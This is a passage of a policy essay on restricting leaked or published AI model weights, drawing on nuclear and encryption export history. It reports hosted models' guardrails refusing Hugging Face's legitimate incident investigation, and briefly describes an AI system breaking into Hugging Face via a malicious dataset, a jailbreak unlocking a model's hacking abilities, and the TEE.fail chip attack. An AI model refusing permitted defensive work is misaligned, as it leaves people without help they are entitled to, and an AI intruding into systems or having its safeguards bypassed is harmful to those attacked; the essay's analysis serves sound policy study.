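Developers could also try to make a stolen file useless on chips they haven't approved. They would store the weights only in encrypted form, and each approved chip would contain a secret key. Before decrypting the weights, a chip would have to prove that it is genuine and is running approved software. The readable weights would then exist only inside approved chips, and someone who copied the file from a disk would get scrambled data. Baker and colleagues think such a system might make it possible to check even small-scale use of a leading model.

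Current hardware is not secure enough to enforce such limits. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys that processors use to prove they are genuine, then used those keys to get around the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Baker and colleagues also point out that governments may not trust the companies that make the chips, and that owners might have to replace chips that lack the necessary security.

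Even with perfect chips, the encryption protects only the encrypted copies. If an engineer takes a readable copy during training, or an attacker extracts one from a single faulty chip, that copy will run on any hardware with enough memory. Tying weights to hardware can therefore help prevent leaks, but it can't limit the use of an unprotected copy once one exists.

To limit use after a leak, chips would have to block the model from running. A list of banned models would miss a slightly altered copy, so the chips would have to run only models that some authority had approved. A student would then need permission to run a home-made model, and the authority would have great power over everyone who uses AI. Baker and colleagues suggest reducing that danger by requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses such a mechanism for enforcement. A thief could still use the millions of older chips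 that have no such restriction.

### Harms that need only one copy

Someone who wants a leaked model's help with a pathogen might use a few thousand words of advice a day, and one server can generate 1.5 million words an hour. Chip controls can therefore do almost nothing to prevent this use, although it could kill more people than any other.

Breaking into one company also takes only one server. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to get through AISI's hardest simulated network. OpenAI does not publish the model's size, but if a stolen model of K3's size worked at the same pace, the server would cost about $1,340 to rent for that time. The server could run up to 16 such attacks at once, or about 25 a day. The number of chips a thief has therefore limits how many companies they can attack each day, but not whether they can attack a particular one.

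Several harms that affect many people need few chips. One server could send 1,000 words a day to each of about 36,000 fraud targets. A government that wanted K3 to read 1,000 words a day from each of 100 million citizens would need to process about 133 billion tokens a day. In Umans's test, a server read about 390 million tokens a day, so the government would need about 340 servers, or 2,700 chips. It could probably use a smaller model, which would need fewer chips.

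The harms that require very many chips involve huge numbers of agents working continuously. A state might use these agents to do AI research faster than the leading developers, or to replace much of the staff of its army and intelligence services. Chip controls could considerably limit these uses of a stolen model, at least for several years.

The need for uranium kept Aum Shinrikyo from building a nuclear bomb. Chip controls could not keep a group with Aum's money from running a stolen model, and one server would be enough for the worst things such a group might attempt. The controls mainly restrict states, which are also best able to make or smuggle chips.

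## How well has the law restricted dangerous information?

A shortage of chips can't stop someone from running a stolen model on one server, but a government can still make it a crime to copy or share the weights. The United States has tried before to restrict dangerous information by law. It restricted nuclear weapons data, which can't be used to build a bomb without scarce fissile material, and encryption, which takes no scarce material to use.

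### Secret from the start

Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing fissile material is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists until the government releases it. Unlike most government secrets, it doesn't need an official to classify it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the rule applies even to people who work the information out for themselves. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified the result.

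A person who passes on Restricted Data commits a crime if they have reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

In 1979, the US government sued to stop The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the article together from interviews and published material. Government lawyers argued that the danger came from combining the ideas. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that March. He doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop one faster.

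The injunction lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who had followed the case, described much of the same design in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper, the Press Connection, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and The Progressive ran Morland's article in November.

Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so readers without fissile material could not build the design. India and North Korea have since announced hydrogen bomb tests, and their engineers may well have read Morland, but both countries had to spend years producing fissile material first. The law failed to keep the design secret, but this did little visible harm because building a bomb still required fissile material.

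Zhang and Henderson think that published weights could themselves be Restricted Data if people can extract nuclear weapons information from them. For a hosted model, the law might apply only to particular answers, because a filter might block the information. If they are right, the law gives the US government an unusually strong power to stop a release, but only over nuclear information, where a leak is least useful because a weapon also requires fissile material.

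American law has no equivalent for pathogens or hacking. European export law has gone a little further in biology. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier get an export licence before an American journal published his paper on how bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. It granted the licence, and the paper appeared in full.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. In practice they could freely export mass-market programs only if they used short keys, typically 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, 40-bit keys.

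In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found one in three and a half hours with 250 workstations that tried about 100 billion keys an hour. American companies could sell 128-bit encryption at home. At Goldberg's speed, trying every 128-bit key would have taken

2¹²⁸ / 10¹¹ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁷ hours,

or about 4 × 10²³ years.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Supporters later sent a newer version to Europe on paper, and volunteers there scanned thousands of pages to recreate the program.

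Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program and learned that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place.

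Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the courts. American companies were losing foreign customers, and online shopping needed strong encryption. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. Under the new rules, companies could export most retail encryption products after a single review, and anyone could post source code online after notifying the government.

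The old controls did affect what companies shipped, though they didn't stop determined people from getting strong encryption. For much of the 1990s, American web browsers sold abroad came with weak encryption, which presumably helped American spies read the traffic of people who didn't look for anything better. The weak versions also outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported them and that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using them.

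Encryption is especially hard to control because one good programmer can write it from published mathematics. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, so if a government restricts such a model, far fewer people can offer a substitute.

### The exclusion for published information

Export rules have long covered software and unpublished technical data, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out. But they generally exclude anything that is already public. A company may need a licence to send a file to one engineer in another country, yet posting the same file publicly usually takes it outside the rules. Zeitouni (2022), a law review note, finds that current regulation does not comprehensively control free and open-source software.

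There are good reasons for this exclusion, since a licence to export something that anyone can download would achieve little, and requiring a licence to publish raises the free speech problem that Bernstein took to court. But it also means that publishing a model's weights, the most complete way of giving the model away, is the least regulated. An AI developer only has to upload a file to use this gap, whereas PGP's supporters had to print and scan a book to use a similar one.

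### A control on weights that nobody had to obey

In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department created an export control specifically for weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists among the reasons the danger that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks or run mass surveillance.

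The control covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to many countries, even to a data centre they rented there. There were exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the government's reason, which was that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The rule also exempted closed models less advanced than the best open-weight one, since requiring a licence for them would protect very little. Each stronger open release could therefore have exempted more closed models.

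Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it. The administration repealed it in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms the repeal and that the government never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091, the classification for weights, among the deleted parts, although a few provisions on chips survive. The Bureau's summary mentions no replacement control on weights.

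The control would have done little to deter thieves, because stealing trade secrets is already a crime. It would have helped mainly by limiting where companies kept copies of their weights, giving thieves fewer places to try.

### Eighteen days in June

The government next tried to restrict access to models rather than copies of weights. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, the company's two most capable models. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for all customers.

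The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that another American company had raised a more serious concern with officials, warning that researchers could get past the guardrails and reach the model's full hacking abilities.

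On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 but did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026), the Commerce Department ended the whole directive on 30 June, 18 days after it began.

The legal basis was shaky. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model as controlled technology, or access to a model as an export. Its published advice since 2009 had been that a foreigner who uses software on an American server, without receiving any code, has not received an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that at least some members thought the department lacked the power to control it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the directive ended soon afterwards, so the case may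 never settle the question.

In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) sees the reversal as evidence that such restrictions are hard to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. According to an essay in Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised that any business could download it. But CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as weaker at hacking, so it was not a full replacement. Cody also notes that Anthropic agreed to extra protections before the controls ended. The government may have lifted the controls because it got what it wanted.

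The directive cut off access within hours because the models ran on computers where Anthropic could switch them off. If someone had already stolen a copy of the weights, the directive would have stopped Anthropic's customers from using the models, but the thief could have kept using them.

### Where export controls can work

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues against relying on export controls because controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. The encryption rules fit that pattern well. Khawam still sees a use for export controls at the right chokepoints, but the two views are closer than they may seem, since a chokepoint has to be something a government can withhold.

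A published file of model weights clearly isn't a chokepoint, but a government could act on the chips that train a model, on the developer before release, or on the companies that host the model afterwards. The November 2026 rule on rented computing acts on the chips. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* similarly distinguishes cloud computing, which is constrained by the physical limits of its processors, from open-source AI, which lacks that kind of chokepoint.

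Hosted access is harder to classify. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* suggests that regulating it may be even harder than regulating software. Because resellers and false accounts can hide who is using a model, that seems right if the government wants to admit some users and exclude others, but not if it is willing to turn the model off for everyone.

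### Are weights speech?

A US rule against publishing weights would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. The Progressive case is a weak precedent for such a rule because the government dropped the case before an appeals court could decide whether the injunction was lawful.

How far the law can restrict AI weights depends largely on whether they count as speech. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that they mostly don't, because weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to explain ideas to each other. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expression. If so, restrictions would face strict scrutiny, and the government would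 have to show that it had a compelling reason and that the rule was no broader than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that weights may have some protection but argues that this wouldn't rule out safety laws in general.

Rozenshtein's comparison of weights with source code is persuasive, because nobody learns an idea by reading a trillion numbers. But researchers do study weights to find out how models work, and a ban on publishing them would stop much of that research. Courts have also let governments restrict code because of what it does. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online.

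A ruling that the First Amendment does not protect AI weights might not be enough to allow restrictions on their release. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, yet they also conclude that restricting open release would be an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build free speech protections into any licensing system from the start rather than wait for the courts to decide. The Supreme Court set out such protections in Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and prove that the film was unlawful.

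Those conditions would be hard to meet for AI. A government would need to test a model within a short deadline and then show a judge why releasing it would be dangerous, perhaps without revealing the dangerous information. The judge in The Progressive's case could read the whole article, but no judge can read a set of weights, so the court would have to rely on tests, and experts would dispute them.

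### What a ban on publication would require

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A ban would first have to define which models it covers. A threshold of training compute is easy to check, but Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold each year, so a model that took 10²⁶ operations this year could be matched with 10²⁵ next year. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would last longer, but testers would have to remove a model's guardrails first, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

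The ban would also need foreign support. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and an American law can't stop them from uploading files in China. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. The article still supports a ban on dangerous models, and compares this objection to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. The comparison is partly right, since many people won't go looking for an illegal file. But a ban on models is harder to enforce than a ban on guns, because a single illegal copy can be duplicated for everyone who wants one.

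Just Security argues that export controls on open-source models would be porous because they would limit only some people's access to public information. Letting friendly users download a model while keeping others out would require identity checks on everyone who downloads it, and the model would then no longer be open. Even then, a single approved user could pass the file on.

Restrictions on use are easier to enforce than restrictions on access. Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, according to an essay in Lawfare. The order may protect the Pentagon from a flawed or hostile model, but it doesn't keep the weights from anyone else.

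### Before and after

Before a model's weights are published, the law only has to regulate the few companies that can train a leading model. They have offices, bank accounts and thousands of employees, and they can't easily hide the chips they use. If the courts allowed it, a government could make them test a model, delay its release or keep it under guard, and fines would matter to them. This makes unpublished weights easier to regulate than encryption was in the 1990s, when a student could write the restricted software. Cremean (2026) warns against overzealous export controls on AI, and a narrow rule for a few companies would also be easier to defend in court than a general ban on sharing models.

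The same companies could still move abroad, or a foreign rival could publish something similar. Chinese law would therefore matter as much as American law while Chinese companies lead in open weights. If a law worked in only one of the two countries, the main effect would be that the rest of the world used the other country's open-weight models.

After publication or a leak, courts can punish whoever was responsible, but that does not recover the file. A British court convicted Klaus Fuchs in March 1950, six months after the Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb. Governments can also order websites to delete weights and forbid cloud companies to run them. This would keep a leaked model out of most businesses, much as the encryption rules kept strong keys out of ordinary browsers. It would have the least effect on criminals and hostile governments, the main reason to control the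 weights.

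## Which lessons of nuclear control still hold for AI weights?

The law helps control weights mainly before a file gets out, and the same is probably true of other controls. Since 1945 governments have tried to contain nuclear weapons by vetting scientists, guarding buildings, counting uranium and making bargains with each other. Some of these practices worked only because fissile material is hard to make. One way to identify them is to ask how well each practice would have worked if fissile material had been easy to make.

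### Bombs from glass and metal

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. To keep this secret, Szilard would have to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the idea.

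If the US government then closed every university physics department, the students it forced out would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects many cities to be destroyed even in the optimistic version of this scenario.

Bostrom also describes "moderately easy nukes", which take five semi-skilled people a year to build and have a yield of a few kilotons. He thinks most cities would escape destruction in that world, although a rich group like Aum Shinrikyo would be much more dangerous than Aum was. Elsewhere he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (about 8,000 people worldwide) would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. Each of them could act alone if bombs were easy to make, but with moderately easy nukes each would need four partners,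 and the police would have a year to notice.

A weapon that takes a small team to make can still be intolerable if it does enough harm. If five people could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He therefore worries about both moderate harm that is extremely easy to cause and extreme harm that is moderately easy to cause. Hacking with a leaked model is closer to the first because it takes one server, and making a pathogen is closer to the second because it takes a laboratory. Nobody has shown that today's models could cause harm on the scale Bostrom has in mind, which would kill at least 15% of the world's people or halve the world economy for more than a decade.

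The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that policies designed around extreme and unlikely cases tend to go badly, and that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. These objections are a good reason to be wary of Bostrom's most drastic remedy, in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around their neck. They matter less if the thought experiment is used only to sort nuclear practices.

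AI weights closely resemble Bostrom's "easy nukes" only after they leak. The method for making an easy nuke is a short idea that any good student could think of, so nobody could keep it secret for long. Nobody could guess a model's trillion weights, and training a similar model takes tens of thousands of chips. Secrecy should therefore last longer for weights, but only until someone publishes a comparable model.

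| Practice | If bombs were easy to make | For AI weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff and dividing knowledge | Buys a little time | Holds until a leak or release |
| Physical protection | Has almost nothing to protect | Holds until a leak or release |
| Counting material | Fails | Holds only through chips |
| A cartel of suppliers | Fails | Holds mainly through chips |
| Trading access for inspection | Fails | Holds through chips and hosted access |
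| International ownership | Fails | Holds only through chips |
| Rollback | Fails | Fails |

### Guarding people and buildings

The Manhattan Project investigated its staff and told most of them only what their jobs required. Many of the women who ran the uranium-separating machines at Oak Ridge learned what they had been making from the news about Hiroshima. Neither measure stopped Klaus Fuchs from spying for the Soviet Union. He had passed British vetting, and his work as a theorist required him to understand the whole bomb.

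Bostrom thinks screening people can help for a while. A dangerous new technique in biology may at first need special equipment and training, so only people in a certain kind of laboratory can use it for several years. Choosing those people more carefully would meaningfully reduce the risk during those years, and governments could use the time to prepare something more lasting. Screening could help an AI developer in much the same way while nobody else can build its model.

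Dividing access should work better for weights than it did for bomb designs. Fuchs could memorise the bomb's important dimensions, but a model's weights can take up a terabyte, far more than anyone could memorise. A company can therefore let hundreds of engineers work on a model while allowing very few of them to copy the weights.

Physical protection also carries over to AI weights, but with less room for mistakes. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Oak Ridge and painted slogans on the outside of the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium. To steal any uranium, they would still have had to get through the walls and carry the metal away, and the next inventory would have shown a shortage. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing.

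### Practices that need something to count

Nuclear inspectors track fissile material because every bomb needs it and it is hard to make. Copying AI weights requires no comparable material, so AI inspectors would have to count chips instead. Counting chips works best for clusters big enough to train a leading model and works badly for the single server that can run one.

Capable models are also starting to run on hardware outside data centres. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and takes up about 408 GB at 4 bits per parameter. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open* (2026), the model can run on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. Inspectors who counted only data-centre chips would miss copies running on desktop computers.

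A cartel of suppliers, like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, could take two forms in AI. Developers could agree not to publish dangerous models, or the makers of chips and chipmaking machines could agree on whom to supply. An agreement among developers is more fragile, because one developer can break it by publishing its weights to everyone, while a nuclear supplier that breaks an agreement equips only the customer that takes delivery of its heavy machinery. The chip trade has fewer essential suppliers than there are developers, and each sale still equips only one buyer.

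The Nonproliferation Treaty is partly a trade. Countries renounce the bomb and accept inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but nearly every other country belongs. If bombs were easy to make, the civilian technology would still have some value, but inspectors could not check that a country was keeping its promise not to build them.

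Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which would make a similar trade in AI. Participating countries would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together keep essential inputs such as chips from countries that stayed out. Hatz also notes a familiar criticism that such clubs can widen the gap between rich and poor countries, as critics say the nuclear regime did.

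If the club gives its members weights, it can't take them back when a member expels the inspectors. But a chip supplier can stop selling new chips, just as Russia can stop sending fuel to Iran's power station at Bushehr, and a developer can cut off hosted access even faster. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own machines. Customers know that a supplier can cut them off, however, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June 2026. A government may therefore prefer a weaker model that it controls.

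The most ambitious nuclear proposal was international ownership. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, published a plan drawn up mainly by a panel under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. The panel doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes, because the same plant can serve a power station or a bomb. If only the authority could own such plants, any national one would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

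The United States took a modified version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Some of the works Hatz reviews blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Another concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. It draws the lesson that rivals will not consider an agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. By the same account, the Nonproliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

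For AI, the equivalent would be an authority with sole permission to run very large training clusters. An undeclared cluster of 32,000 advanced chips would then be a violation, whatever its owner claimed to be doing. The authority could also keep the most dangerous weights in a few well-guarded places. The plan would first need the consent of both the United States and China, and it would fail once rivals could train equally dangerous models on small clusters. Hatz cites recent work by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revives the idea anyway, on the grounds that new technologies may need solutions as ambitious as those of 1946.

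### Giving up what one already has

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. President F. W. de Klerk had its six bombs dismantled before the country joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in July 1991, and told the public about them only in 1993. Inspectors then had to check that South Africa had not kept any bomb material. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and compared this with the amount South Africa declared. The two figures agreed within the uncertainty of the old plant's records.

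This check was possible because each kilogram of enriched uranium came out of a known plant and could be in only one place. South Africa also destroyed most of its weapon designs, but nobody could verify their destruction in the same way. Outsiders could accept this because a hidden design was of little use without enriched uranium.

A developer that deletes a model can't give comparable evidence, because it may have kept another copy, and its training records would show only that the weights once existed. To give up an AI capability in a way others can check, a developer has to give up chips. But dismantling a training cluster does not stop anyone from running models already trained on it.

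Even after giving up its nuclear weapons, South Africa had to guard the uranium from them, which it kept at a site called Pelindaba. In November 2007, armed men got through the site's electric fence and shot an employee, but they did not reach the uranium.

### Research without release

Governments with nuclear weapons kept studying them in guarded laboratories and restricted who could see the results. Physicists had tried to restrict results before governments did. From 1939 Szilard urged colleagues to hold back papers on fission, but a rival group in Paris published anyway. American journals later began withholding papers, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed their absence and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. In a study that Hatz reviews, Katja Grace finds that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best, though his efforts probably contributed to later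 censorship.

Bostrom would also restrict some research. He advises against work on enriching uranium with lasers, because a method that needs less energy or a smaller plant would make bombs easier to build, and slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth that risk. More generally, he wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones they protect against. AI makes this difficult because a model's hacking ability is hard to separate from its programming ability, though Thinking Machines hopes some dangerous knowledge in biology will be easier to leave out of models.

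Restricting the spread of results is harder for an AI laboratory, because the result is the model itself. If someone steals the weights before the laboratory decides whether to publish them, the thief gets everything that publication would have provided.

Security therefore has to be ready before the model becomes dangerous. This is hard to time because developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. They also save copies of the weights throughout training, so a nearly finished version exists for weeks before the final one. A company that waits for alarming test results before it improves its security will already have dangerous weights that are poorly guarded, and moving up a security level could easily take longer than the training did.

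### Rules for developing and for releasing

Several developers have published frameworks that treat building a model and releasing it as separate decisions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required safeguards before releasing models at its "High" level, and also while developing those at its "Critical" level. Meta's first framework, also from 2025, barred the release of "high" risk models and called for stopping work on "critical" ones whose risk Meta could not reduce. Anthropic applied two standards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, one for what users could get from the model and another for protecting its weights.

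Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), the second version of its rules, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. It distinguishes five kinds of deployment, from internal use through several stages of limited access to open release. Staff test the model before adding safeguards and rate its risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. This order suits the problem of theft, because a thief would prefer a model without safeguards.

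The timing of Meta's security rules is less clear. In the introduction, Meta says it would "deploy or develop" a model that substantially contributes to a catastrophe only when safeguards are in place. But in describing its tests, it says the risk rating determines which security measures must be ready before it considers deployment. If the rules apply only from that point, they would come too late to protect a model from theft during training. Meta does try to predict a model's abilities early by comparing it with similar existing models, which could warn it in time.

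Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the same standards apply to open, hosted and closed models. But some of the protections it lists for Muse Spark, such as monitoring live traffic, work only while Meta hosts the model. An open release would have to meet the same standards without them. Meta says it will update its published risk report when it moves a model from closed deployment to open release.

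Meta has released its weights in stages. Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 of its model, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes tools for training it further. When Meta released those weights, it had been offering a better version, 1.3, on its own computers for six weeks. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the company held back that version's most intensive reasoning mode until it had finished extra safety tests. It could not have held the mode back if it had published the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would publish 1.3's weights too.

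Thinking Machines recommends releasing a model in stages. For example, a developer might first give a few defenders hosted access, then let the public use the model under monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before publishing the weights, the developer can also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on its computers. This allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access, but the developer can still monitor customers and cut them off.

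All of this depends on the weights staying secure in the meantime, so a developer's security rules should be about as strict as its release rules. If a company judges that publishing a model would be unacceptable, but there is a 20% chance each year that someone steals the weights and spreads them, then each year it accepts a fifth of the risk it refused to take. The risk is smaller if the thief is a government that keeps the weights to itself.

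By that measure, some security rules have been too weak. In 2025 Google DeepMind's framework recommended security at about RAND's SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal groups, but a criminal group would need much less hardware to hack with the weights than a rival laboratory would need to do AI research with them.

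### What restriction costs

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts most of the world's open-weight models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend.

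Hugging Face first tried to work out what had happened using leading hosted models, but their guardrails blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. The model helped analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would normally have taken days.

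The incident is good evidence that guardrails can hinder defenders more than attackers, but not that publishing weights makes people safer overall. Hugging Face did not know when it published its account whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. It also has a commercial interest in open models, though it says the episode is not an argument against guardrails on hosted ones. A hosted model with fewer refusals for approved security specialists might have worked, but a company would need approval before the attack and would have to send its logs to an outsider.

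Open weights have also helped safety research. Thinking Machines points out that outside researchers learned how shallow refusal training is by examining and altering published weights. A developer could give selected researchers the same access to an unpublished model, but the developer would then decide who could look for flaws.

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that restriction may move risk without reducing it. If people can't download a good model legally, some will use illegal copies or turn to companies in countries with looser rules, where nobody can check what they do. As evidence, the paper cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned public AI tools. The survey shows how readily people evade bans at work, but the tools were mostly hosted, so it is weak evidence of who would look for illegal weights.

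The paper is more convincing about poor countries. It cites a count of the regions where big cloud companies rent out AI chips, with 49 in the United States and China together and 52 in the rest of the world. A country without such chips can't train a leading model, but it can adapt a smaller open-weight one to its own language and run it on ordinary servers. Without open weights, it would have to send its data to foreign companies that could cut it off.

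In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues more broadly against concentrating AI in a few institutions. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and doubts that anyone with absolute power would use it well. Meta gains from this view, but the worry is reasonable, especially about an Acheson-Lilienthal authority for AI. Spreading a capability creates a balance only if it helps people defend themselves. A hospital can use a hacking model to find flaws in its own systems before an attacker does, but being able to make a pathogen wouldn't help it protect its patients from one.

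Restriction is therefore easiest to justify for a few models with new and dangerous abilities, especially in biology. Holding back a model that is no better than one already available achieves almost nothing. Thinking Machines reasoned this way when it published Inkling, although it adds that matching existing models is not enough to make a release safe. If every developer compared its model only with the last one published, small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any single release looking reckless.

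### Does the comparison mislead?

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, thinks nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), she notes that a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She would prefer the government to have time to deal with the many threats AI poses.

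Gibbons does find the comparison useful for showing how much power one person can have. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Unlike a missile, which kills directly, a model does harm through what others later do with it. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. An AI equivalent would require a second approval, perhaps from outside the company, before a developer publishes weights. Meta's framework provides for consultation and oversight by its board, but leaves approval to its executives.

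Gibbons objects mainly to officials who treat nuclear history as a plan to follow. Hatz defends other uses of the comparison. The works in the review use nuclear history to borrow strategic concepts, draw lessons from failed policies, and make radical proposals easier to discuss, none of which requires AI to be much like a bomb. Asking which nuclear practices would survive easy nukes is closer to Hatz's use, because the answer depends on where the comparison fails. The review is weaker evidence that the comparison is useful in general, because Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, and writers who saw no lessons in that history were unlikely to appear.

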